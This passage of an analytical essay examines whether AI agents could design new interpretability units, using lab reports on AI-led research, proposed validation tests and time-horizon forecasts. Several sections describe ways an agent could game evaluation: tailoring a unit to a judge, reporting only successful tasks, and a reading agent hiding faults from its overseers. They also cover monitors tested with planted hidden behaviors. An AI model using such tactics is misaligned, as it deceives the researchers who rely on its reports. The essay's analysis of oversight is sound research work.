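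In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues included a task that asked models to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. This requires deciding what is worth measuring, so it somewhat resembles level 7. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The result is less damning if they would also have rejected most first drafts by people, but the fact that no model succeeded still fits the pattern.

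The third sign is missing for now. There is good evidence that agents choose experiments well but almost none that they choose research questions well, and several attempts to find such evidence have failed.

### Picking a better next step than a person

Anthropic's June 2026 essay on AI development describes a test of whether Claude could suggest better next steps in research than Anthropic employees had chosen. Researchers reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which employees had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. They found 129 moments when the employee chose a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. They showed Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the employee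 had suggested the better step. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. These results are easy to misread because the test used only moments when the employee had gone off course.

Anthropic chose moments at which its researchers were known to have gone wrong, so this result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgment than they did. Suppose two equally good researchers each make the wrong choice at 30% of decisions, independently. At the moments when the first one went wrong, the second will have the better idea 70% of the time, and the same would be true with their roles swapped. A score of 64% is therefore about what we might see from a model that was no better than the researchers.

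Anthropic says openly that the comparison isn't like for like, and a footnote in the essay gives the missing half. On a separate set of 127 moments at which the person's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview would win 64% of the time after detours and 20% after strong moves, then its chance of winning at a randomly chosen moment is

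$$0.64\,p + 0.20\,(1-p)$$

where *p* is the share of detours. With detours at one moment in five, it would win 29% of the time. It would have to be a rather poor research team, going wrong at more than two thirds of its decisions, before the model won more often than it lost. Real sessions also contain many moments that are neither detours nor strong moves, so this is only a rough guide.

The judge's hindsight adds to the bias. After a detour, hindsight favored the model, because the judge could see that the person's choice had failed, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. After a strong move, it favored the person instead.

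These problems matter less when comparing models, since every model faced the same moments and the same kind of judge. The rise from 51% to 64% in about five months is probably real, and it concerns decisions that researchers make many times a day. But those decisions are about how to continue an investigation after the person has chosen what to investigate.

### What it means that Claude "leads" 26% of the work

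The same essay describes the division of labor at Anthropic in mid-2026. People supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals. Anthropic thinks people are better, for now, at picking important problems, judging whether a result is reliable and recognizing when to give up on an approach. One employee said that humans have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them much faster than before.

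The essay describes direction-setting as a single-digit share of the work but doesn't explain how that share was measured. If it were 5%, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to 20 times, even if everything else took no time. The essay also says that employees using capable models now have far more new ideas and projects than Anthropic can pursue. This suggests that the ability to choose among ideas has become scarcer there than the ideas themselves, and TASTE found that models are bad at choosing.

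In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and AI-led work to AL5, full autonomy. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes AL4 as work in which AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise.

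The share had been around 1% early in the year. As of August, AI collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) also reports that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part of the work Anthropic measured.

To get these figures, Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and listed about 15,000 tasks. It organized them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

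A Claude model grading Claude's contribution may be too generous or too strict. A constant bias would distort the 26% but not the direction of the trend, and the rise from about 1% is too steep to blame on the grader alone. The definition of "AI-led" is a bigger problem than the grader for judging where ideas come from, because a task can count as AI-led even though a person wrote the high-level prompt, which is usually the source of the question and the unit of analysis. For example, a person who writes "Find the features in this model that respond to deception" has already chosen features as the unit of analysis.

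A percentage of tasks also gives little weight to rare decisions. Suppose an interpretability project has 20 tasks that count equally, and a person does only one of them, deciding to divide up the model's weights instead of its activity. AI leads 95% of that project, even though the other 19 tasks wouldn't exist without the person's idea.

### OpenAI and Google

In OpenAI's best-known example, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of a smaller model called Luna, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant. A researcher wrote the prompt, which covered training configurations, the choice of processors, launching scripts and verifying the run. The Decoder published it in partly redacted form. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

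That is impressive, and the report describes the prompt as fairly underspecified, but the prompt still asked for a known kind of result using existing tools. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol was weaker at designing training recipes than at running experiments, so the Luna example is better evidence of an ability to carry out research than to set its direction.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers its whole research organization. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. It says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which does well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

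OpenAI also sorted the text its coding agents produce by type of research work and found that high-level planning was a minimal share. This supports its statement less than it appears to, because planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. A decision to stop studying features and start studying weights fits in a sentence, while the code that follows runs to thousands of lines.

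Its figures on human intervention are more direct. Over the last six months of data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The count doesn't distinguish correcting a file name from telling the agent that its whole approach was wrong.

Google DeepMind described a similar situation in October. The news site Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

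| Laboratory | Figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | Research and development work that Claude "leads" |
| OpenAI | More than half | Successful four-to-eight-hour tasks with at least one human intervention |
| Google DeepMind | About 88% | Code changes that a person had to steer or contribute to |

These figures can't show that Anthropic is further along than Google, because a person who supervises a task that Claude "leads" might well count as steering under Google's measure. Both companies' figures do show that people were still involved in most of the work in the second half of 2026.

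None of the three figures is specific to interpretability. OpenAI's covers everyone in its research organization, including those who build infrastructure. Anthropic's covers model development in general, and Google's covers code. The closest equivalent from interpretability teams is the credit they give in their papers. The teams behind weight components, natural language autoencoders and the J-space all credited the central idea to people.

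### Outside checks and better measurements

METR, an outside evaluator, spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other laboratories. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

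Doubling the pace is a large effect, but it leaves plenty of room for human ideas. By Amdahl's law, agents could double the speed of a project while people still did half of it by hand, as long as the agents did the other half almost instantly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the assessment's analysis of what might hold back further progress, which would have been the most relevant part here. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

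Staff surveys are weaker evidence still. In a March 2026 poll at Anthropic, 130 employees from its research teams estimated, at the median, that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and an estimate of output doesn't show whose idea the work was. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its survey of model use provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and accurate answers to such questions are known to be hard to get.

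Laboratories also have reasons to overstate both how fast research is being automated and how far people remain in charge. The first may please investors, and Anthropic has recently listed its shares, while the second may please regulators. It is mildly reassuring that the three laboratories report both at once, but outsiders have little way to check. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, states that evidence on research automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic has said that it will give independent evaluators from several organizations enough access to monitor its figures.

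*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper, proposed a broader set of measurements, including the capital share of research spending (roughly, how much goes on computing instead of people), how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. Anthropic's measurements partly overlap with this list. Anthropic reports how it divides computing between safety and other research, and that its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions agents made in August. Its measurements don't cover how researchers spend their time, and neither does OpenAI's report, which classifies what agents write.

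Time would be the most useful of the three for judging whether human ideas are still the bottleneck. If people keep supplying the ideas while agents speed up the experiments, choosing problems should take a growing share of researchers' week. If agents take over the ideas too, the time spent choosing should also fall, with no loss in research quality. But even accurate time records would leave out ideas people have outside work, and they couldn't show whether a researcher who spent an hour choosing a direction had thought of it or had approved a suggestion from Claude.

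A record of who proposed each project would fill that gap with little effort. Epoch AI has suggested sorting logs of AI use into categories such as writing code and deciding which experiment to run next, and OpenAI has already applied those categories to its agents. A laboratory could also note, before there were any results, whether a person or an agent first suggested the question, the unit and the method. It would have to keep the suggestions that people turned down, because otherwise the record would show how often researchers accept an agent's ideas but not whether the rejected ones were any good.

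## How to test a new unit of analysis proposed by an agent

Even if a laboratory could confirm from its records that an agent proposed a new kind of unit, the researchers would still have to find out whether the unit is any good. To count as the fifth sign, it would have to beat existing units on tests the researchers chose before seeing it. Five tests would cover most of what they need to know, but a bad unit could pass any one of them.

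This section illustrates the tests with an invented unit, the "relay", which is a message that one layer adds to the residual stream and particular later layers read. An agent that divides a network into relays might explain why a model continues "the princess lost" with "her" by describing a relay that carries "female" from an early layer to a late one.

### Predicting behavior on unseen inputs

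Someone who has read a description of the relays should be able to predict what the network will do with new text. A language model can make these predictions instead of a person, so it is practical to test thousands of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test, run at Goodfire on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

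The test is easy when the comparison passages are random. The description "Colorado" separates a passage about Denver from one about knitting, but perhaps not from one about Utah. A judge with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a unit is active in 1 passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the unit is active. In 100,000 passages, the judge correctly flags 95 of the 100 where the unit is active and wrongly flags 4,995 others, so about 98% of its flags are wrong.

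A useless unit could pass the test just because its activity is easy to predict. For example, a relay that responds to commas would be predictable even if no later layer used it. The judge should therefore predict the network's output as well as the unit's activity.

The choice of new inputs also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to Goodfire that one original purpose of the field was to anticipate what models do in unexpected situations. Texts drawn at random from the collection the agent worked with are new but not unexpected, so it would be better to hold back whole kinds of input, such as one language or all prompts that contain a hidden trigger.

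Tigges and colleagues also used descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A writer who can't measure the activations and improve the text by trial and error could hardly do this with a vague description.

### Changing the unit and checking the effect

The agent should next write down what it predicts will happen when researchers remove, strengthen or swap a relay, and the researchers should then make those changes. If the "female" relay works as described, removing it should make "her" less likely after "the princess lost" without affecting the model's arithmetic.

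In one experiment, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's real activity with activity that a judge had simulated from the description. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and the simulated activity repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This figure applies to strong activations, which they found matter most and are easiest to describe.

A bad unit could pass a deletion test because almost any large change to a network has some effect. Deleting a tenth of the weights would probably stop the model from writing "her", along with much else. Researchers need to compare the result with what happens when they delete random parts of the same size. They should also give the agent credit for correctly predicting what stays the same.

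Removing a signal from a network is stronger evidence that the model uses it than adding one. If researchers add a strong "Portuguese" signal and the model switches to Portuguese, the later layers evidently respond to the signal, but the model may never produce it on its own. A good unit can still fail a removal test if other parts of the network do the same job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

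### Explaining more with the same number of words

Cao and Yang's condition, that a new concept must be useful enough to justify its definition, becomes simple to apply if the new unit and the existing one get the same number of words. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Researchers pick ten behaviors of a model at random and allow 1,000 words to explain them in terms of features and 1,000 to explain them in terms of relays. Each limit includes the definition of the unit and a description of every unit used. A judge that has never seen the model then reads one explanation and chooses between two possible outputs on each of 200 prompts, where guessing would get about 100 right. For half of the prompts, the researchers have switched off one layer at one token position, a change that favors neither kind of unit.

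| Invented example | Features (old unit) | Relays (new unit) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the unit | 100 words | 280 words |
| Descriptions | 30 features × 30 words = 900 | 18 relays × 40 words = 720 |
| Total length | 1,000 words | 1,000 words |
| Correct on 100 ordinary prompts | 72 | 78 |
| Correct on 100 prompts with a layer switched off | 58 | 78 |
| Correct in total | 130 | 156 |

On ordinary prompts, the relays lead by 6, which could easily be chance. On the altered network, they lead by 20, about three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The relays justify their longer definition, mainly because they describe where information goes, which the features don't.

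The result depends on the length of the explanations. For example, 300 words would be enough to describe six features but not one whole relay. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison at several lengths.

They also need to check how much the judge already knew. Any judge that knows English can guess that "her" follows "the princess lost", whatever the explanation contains. To test for this, they could give the judge a third explanation that uses its 1,000 words to summarize the model's behavior without mentioning any internal parts. If the judge also gets 78 ordinary prompts right with this summary, the relays did not improve its predictions on those prompts, and any evidence for them must come from the altered network.

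A unit can also look concise because it leaves out the difficult part of the network. In a 2024 discussion on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq, who is behind much of the work on weight components, pointed out that SAEs had this problem. Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Papers tended to report the loss on a scale that made the damage look small. Leo Gao agreed and proposed judging SAEs both on how much performance survives the replacement and on how well people can explain when each feature is active. Picking the ten behaviors at random also helps expose what a unit leaves out, because the agent can't choose only the behaviors that suit its unit.

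### Other models and random seeds

A network trained twice from different random starting points ends up with different weights. If relays reflect something general about how networks compute, the agent's method should find similar relays in both trained networks and in other model families.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies this kind of check to Goodfire's claim that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. Tigges and colleagues had found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one model raised its loss, the measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. The paper reports how many neurons 23 open models have to keep to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each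 token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because larger models have many more neurons.

Goodfire's finding looks better with size if one uses the share, which suggests that neurons get cleaner as models grow. It looks worse if one uses the number, which grew about twentyfold and is what matters to someone who wants to read everything behind one prediction.

The same study shows how an impressive property can come from something other than the unit. Some models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Neurons in these subnetworks seem very selective, partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, whose router depends less on what the token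 is.

A bad unit could appear in every model because the agent's method produces it. For example, a program that looks for messages between layers will probably report some in any network. Running the program on an untrained network with random weights would reveal this problem, since any messages it finds there can't have been learned.

Failing this test is less serious than failing the others. A unit that works in only one family of models could still be worth having if that family is widely used. Attention heads, for example, are good units for models that have them, even though some networks don't.

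### Solving a task that older units failed

The last test is whether researchers can do something with the unit that they couldn't do before. For example, agents used natural language autoencoders to find a general concept that they had missed with an SAE.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested individual neurons on several safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering a model's behavior with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in altered models. These results are respectable for a unit that needs no training, but researchers already had tools that were as good or better for detection and steering.

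Researchers can easily forget to compare a new unit with simpler tools. The Stanford blog post *Methodological disaster zone* cites a benchmark called AxBench, on which SAEs did worse than even simple baselines. An agent could make a poor unit look useful by comparing it only with a badly tuned SAE. It could also try hundreds of tasks and report only the one that worked, or combine the unit with a stronger model that would have solved the task anyway. To prevent this, researchers could publish a list of unsolved tasks in advance, then test the same agent on the same budget with the old units, with the new unit, and with no units.

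### Researchers disagree about human proposals too

Researchers have not agreed on a sequence of tests like this one, even for units that people propose. The argument about neurons in autumn 2026 showed how much they disagree.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay published in October by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, argues that the field gave up on neurons because it misread its main examples. Cammarata had helped develop methods for studying individual neurons at OpenAI. The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it responded to a V shape that both share, according to MIT Technology Review's report as summarized in Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

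Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, which introduced many people to superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination. He now says that no later neurons do, and he knows of no other published example. When he retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

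Cammarata's evidence is more tentative for language models. A neuron in a modern model can be strongly positive or negative, and he counts these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

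Better tools account for some of this difference. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated jobs until he looked at the words that followed. In many of these cases it was detecting that "boat" came next, and the old tool covered only earlier words. But he admits that the 90% also depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one considers a single job. He explains many odd combinations as natural growth. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy" and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation is convincing when he can watch the growth happen during training. Without such a history, a determined reader can find a theme in almost any list of texts, so the same reader should also try to explain random mixtures of neurons.

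The replies in MIT Technology Review's report were mostly skeptical. Chris Potts of Stanford said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

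These people are mostly answering different questions. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neurons that have one main function, while Hilton's 0.01% is the share of the model's workings that anyone can explain. Both could be right, just as someone can know most of the words in a contract without understanding what it commits them to. Potts's objection is closer to the last of the five tests, since he wants to know what becomes easier.

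The position paper *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* traces part of the confusion to the word "monosemantic", which researchers use for a unit with a single meaning. It finds five criteria in use:

- The unit is active on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- It has a short description in ordinary language.
- It plays one causal role in the computation.
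- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

The same unit can meet one criterion and fail another. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates on questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute instead of what activates them, and concluded that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

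*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* proposes keeping only two criteria in the definition: the unit must correspond to a single variable that matters in the computation, and dividing it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The proposal is sensible, but people must still choose that level of detail.

Goodfire published a method for dividing a model into weight components in 2026 and argued for neurons a few months later. Exploring both is reasonable, but there is no accepted test for choosing between them. An agent that proposed relays would face the same arguments, probably from less patient critics.

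### Who could do the judging

Human judges are too slow for large numbers of proposals. When Bai and colleagues had experts check interpretability projects by hand, each project took 2.2 hours on average. At that rate, checking 1,000 proposals would take 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

Their agent, MechEvalAgent, does much of this automatically. It examines code and data as well as the paper. The part that repeats the experiments has no access to the report, so it can't copy the expected answer. A separate agent then compares the results. MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of judgments and raised 51 issues they had missed, mostly about reproducing or generalizing the findings.

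In one project, a research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's output and the full model's. MechEvalAgent replicated the experiment and got 0.72. It found that the two results differed because the research agent had used only some of the examples, which a reader would have had no reason to suspect from the report alone.

Some of the 51 issues may be false alarms. Bai and colleagues ran the agent three times and recorded a failure if any run found one. If each run wrongly fails 5% of sound items and their errors are independent, the three runs together will wrongly fail about 14%. However, the experts rated the agent's evaluations above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that most of the issues were real, although the raters were also co-authors.

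An agent of this kind could run most of the five tests on relays. It could collect the predictions, carry out the interventions, compare explanations of equal length and repeat everything on other models. People would still have to choose the tasks and decide whether relays are new or just circuits under another name. For attention heads, the measure based on swapping their weights is another check that needs no human explanation.

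The judge should run on a different underlying model from the agent that proposed the unit. Two copies of one model may accept the same weak argument, and a description full of that model's habitual phrases could help another copy more than anyone else. The proposing agent should also never have access to the judge's scores, because it could then tailor the unit to the judge.

### Units that agents can read and people can't

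If agents do most of the reading, they may prefer units that people can't understand. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues already design tools for agents to read, though for data analysis rather than neural networks. An agent repeatedly rewrites programs that predict a number from the columns of a table. Each program gets one score for accurate predictions and another for how well a language model can answer questions about its behavior after reading only its printed description.

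Both scores improved, and the gains carried over to new data and new questions. Using the new programs improved the results of Copilot CLI, Claude Code and Codex on BLADE, a data-analysis benchmark, by up to 73%. People may well be able to read these programs too, but a program could score well even if they couldn't. A similar search for units could produce relays with 5,000-word descriptions that are easy for a language model to use but too long for anyone to finish reading.

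There is a good case that such units would still make AI safer, because a monitor that only agents can read would be better than none. Researchers can test a deception monitor without understanding how it works by hiding deceptive behavior in a model and counting how often the monitor flags it. The need for monitoring is also urgent. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey explains that people may therefore catch fewer problems by reading what models write, which makes it more important to monitor their internal activity.

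One objection is that people would have to trust the agent that does the reading. If it shared the faults of the model it was examining, or had reasons to hide them, its reports could contain errors that nobody could check. Tests that plant hidden behaviors in a model cover only the faults that people have thought to plant. Lindsey also lists clear public communication about the causes of misbehavior as a growing need, and a laboratory can't explain an incident to the public in terms that its own staff don't understand.

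Unreadable units therefore seem acceptable for detecting known kinds of fault, but much less acceptable as grounds for declaring a model safe. Having an older, well-studied model read the descriptions would reduce the problem of trust, if that model could still understand them.

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes a similar worry in physics. It summarizes a book excerpt in which Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen expects computers to find solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", but thinks other tools, perhaps AI ones, could break the solutions into manageable pieces.

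Another possible test is to teach the new unit to people. Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters solve puzzles built around concepts from the chess program AlphaZero, without explaining the concepts in words. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had understood at least some of the concepts. It is hard to tell how fully they understood them, and they were among the best players in the world. If relays were equally hard to learn, perhaps only a few specialists could check an agent's work.

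### What adoption would add

If other researchers adopted the unit (the sixth sign), that would provide evidence that no planned test can. People who adopt a unit use it on problems its inventor never considered, in models that didn't exist when the tests were written. Some will be looking for reasons to abandon it. If relays survived several years of this, small loopholes in the original tests would hardly matter.

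It would take that long because a unit is useful only once there is software for it, results to build on and people who know how to work with it. Even then, researchers can be wrong about a unit for years. If Cammarata is right, many of them switched from neurons to features partly because they had misread a circuit.

Attention arrives much faster. Within about six weeks of Cammarata's essay, Goodfire had published a technical companion, two researchers at Anthropic had published two studies of neurons, and inneratom-ai had tested 23 models. One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, according to Newsroom America. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.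 An agent's unit would get none of this help if it came from an unknown laboratory, and might get too much if it came from a famous one.

Whether a unit gets used can depend more on changes in laboratories' goals than on the unit's quality. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical problems directly. In December 2026 Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing models completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. A unit designed for complete decomposition now has fewer potential users at both companies, however well it does on the tests.

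Agents could adopt a new unit faster than people do, but the number of times they use it might reflect only which tools someone had installed. A more informative measure would be the number of projects in which an independent team chose the new unit over other available units and obtained a result that others could reproduce.

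## How long human-led design of units is likely to last

Even if an agent's unit passed all five tests and other researchers adopted it, people might still have useful units to propose, and human-led design would continue as long as they did. If they had none, they might still decide which units to keep.

### Two meanings of "viable"

Human-led design is viable as long as people's proposals improve on what agents would find on their own. Even if people no longer propose anything useful, it is viable in a weaker sense as long as they can judge what agents propose.

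People may stop leading the design of units before they stop being able to recognize good designs, because recognizing a good idea is usually easier than having it. The best chess programs overtook human players long ago, yet grandmasters could still learn at least some of AlphaZero's concepts.

Agents might also produce units faster than people can check them, or units with descriptions too long to read, before people run out of ideas worth trying. Anthropic similarly expects that once Claude's code is as good as its engineers' code, people will only review it, and review will become the bottleneck if they can't keep up. If this happened with units, human-designed ones would have the advantage that somebody understood them.

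### From 16 hours to a new paradigm

One way to estimate when agents could take over is to compare a model's task horizon with the time the work takes people. The task horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a 2025 essay, gives a guess of 40 to 1,000 hours for the horizon needed to develop new interpretability paradigms. If the horizon doubles every 100 to 250 days, the essay's model gives a 66% chance that this kind of research becomes automated between 2027 and 2030.

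More recent figures allow a simpler version of the calculation. In spring 2026, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it reaches *H* hours after

$$t = d\,\log_2\left(\frac{H}{16}\right)$$

months. Anthropic reports a recent doubling time of about four months and an earlier one of seven. The dates in the table count from April 2026.

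| Horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 5 months (September 2026) | 9 months (January 2027) |
| 1,000 hours | 24 months (April 2028) | 42 months (October 2029) |

By December 2026, these trends would have raised the horizon to about 64 or 35 hours, and it would have reached 1,000 hours after another 16 or 34 months, respectively. To keep up, METR had to add tasks in its November update that would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

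If 40 hours were enough and the faster trend held, agents could have been proposing good units since September, but there is no known example of an agent doing so. This is only weak evidence against the 40-hour figure, because few people have asked agents for new units and only a few months have passed. Still, it is some reason to think that the true requirement is higher or that the horizon measures the wrong ability.

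The starting point is also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR's suite had few very long tasks, and that people had often guessed their length instead of measuring it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On the four-month doubling trend, the ends of that interval are almost 15 months apart.

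The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis without assuming that METR knew the human completion times exactly. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift the dates in the table by about five months on the faster trend and eight on the slower one. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had used stronger people to time the harder tasks. If it did, the long tasks are longer than recorded, and the horizon has been growing faster than it seems.

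Doublings may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This easy stretch could have made past progress look too fast, but the four-month doubling time doesn't depend on it. According to Anthropic, Claude models went from tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024 to tasks of an hour and a half a year later, doubling every 2.7 months over a range that includes the easy stretch. Over the next year they went from an hour and a half to 12 hours, doubling every four months over a range beyond it. Nobody knows whether there are other easy or hard stretches between 16 and 1,000 hours.

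### What the hours leave out

A model's time horizon mostly measures performance on tasks where a computer can check the result. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding success. This is much harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as it is when choosing a research direction. A model with a 1,000-hour horizon could pursue a testable goal for half a working year, but someone designing a unit may work for months with nothing to test while deciding whether the idea is worth continuing.

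In the shadow evaluations, agents mainly lacked the judgment to stick with their better hypotheses, and a longer time horizon may not provide it. METR's November tests also show a difference between judgment and coding. Models failed to design a useful evaluation and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

It isn't even clear how many hours a new unit takes. The essay's author notes that the time behind published papers is hard to convert into a horizon, since some of that work could have been done in parallel. Failed attempts are a bigger problem. Suppose a serious attempt at a new unit takes a researcher 500 hours and one attempt in 20 succeeds. An agent with a 500-hour horizon could make one such attempt, and the trends reach that horizon 20 or 35 months after April 2026. But each success takes an average of 10,000 hours, which the trends reach only after 37 or 65 months.

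The right figure depends on how easily someone can recognize the successful attempt. If a simple test can pick it out, a laboratory can run 20 agents side by side and keep the best result, so 500 hours is enough. Without such a test, the agent has to notice its own failures and start again, as a good researcher does over a career. The horizon estimate is therefore more useful for predicting when agents could do the labor of designing units than when they will have good ideas for them.

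### The case for an early end

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", made a much bolder forecast in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the forecasters involved now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%. An AI that could replace the best researchers could presumably propose units too, so human proposals might stop adding anything within about a year.

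The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one laboratory, which doesn't show whether humans or AI supply the ideas. The condition about a slowdown also matters, because Anthropic notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on the pace of frontier development.

The better argument comes from Anthropic, which suggests that research judgment may be just another skill that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes, solving linguistic riddles and working out what people believe. On TasteVal, the best models' advantage in choosing experiments has doubled about every three months, which is consistent with this.

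People have also repeatedly underestimated how quickly models would improve. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she considered these estimates much too conservative.

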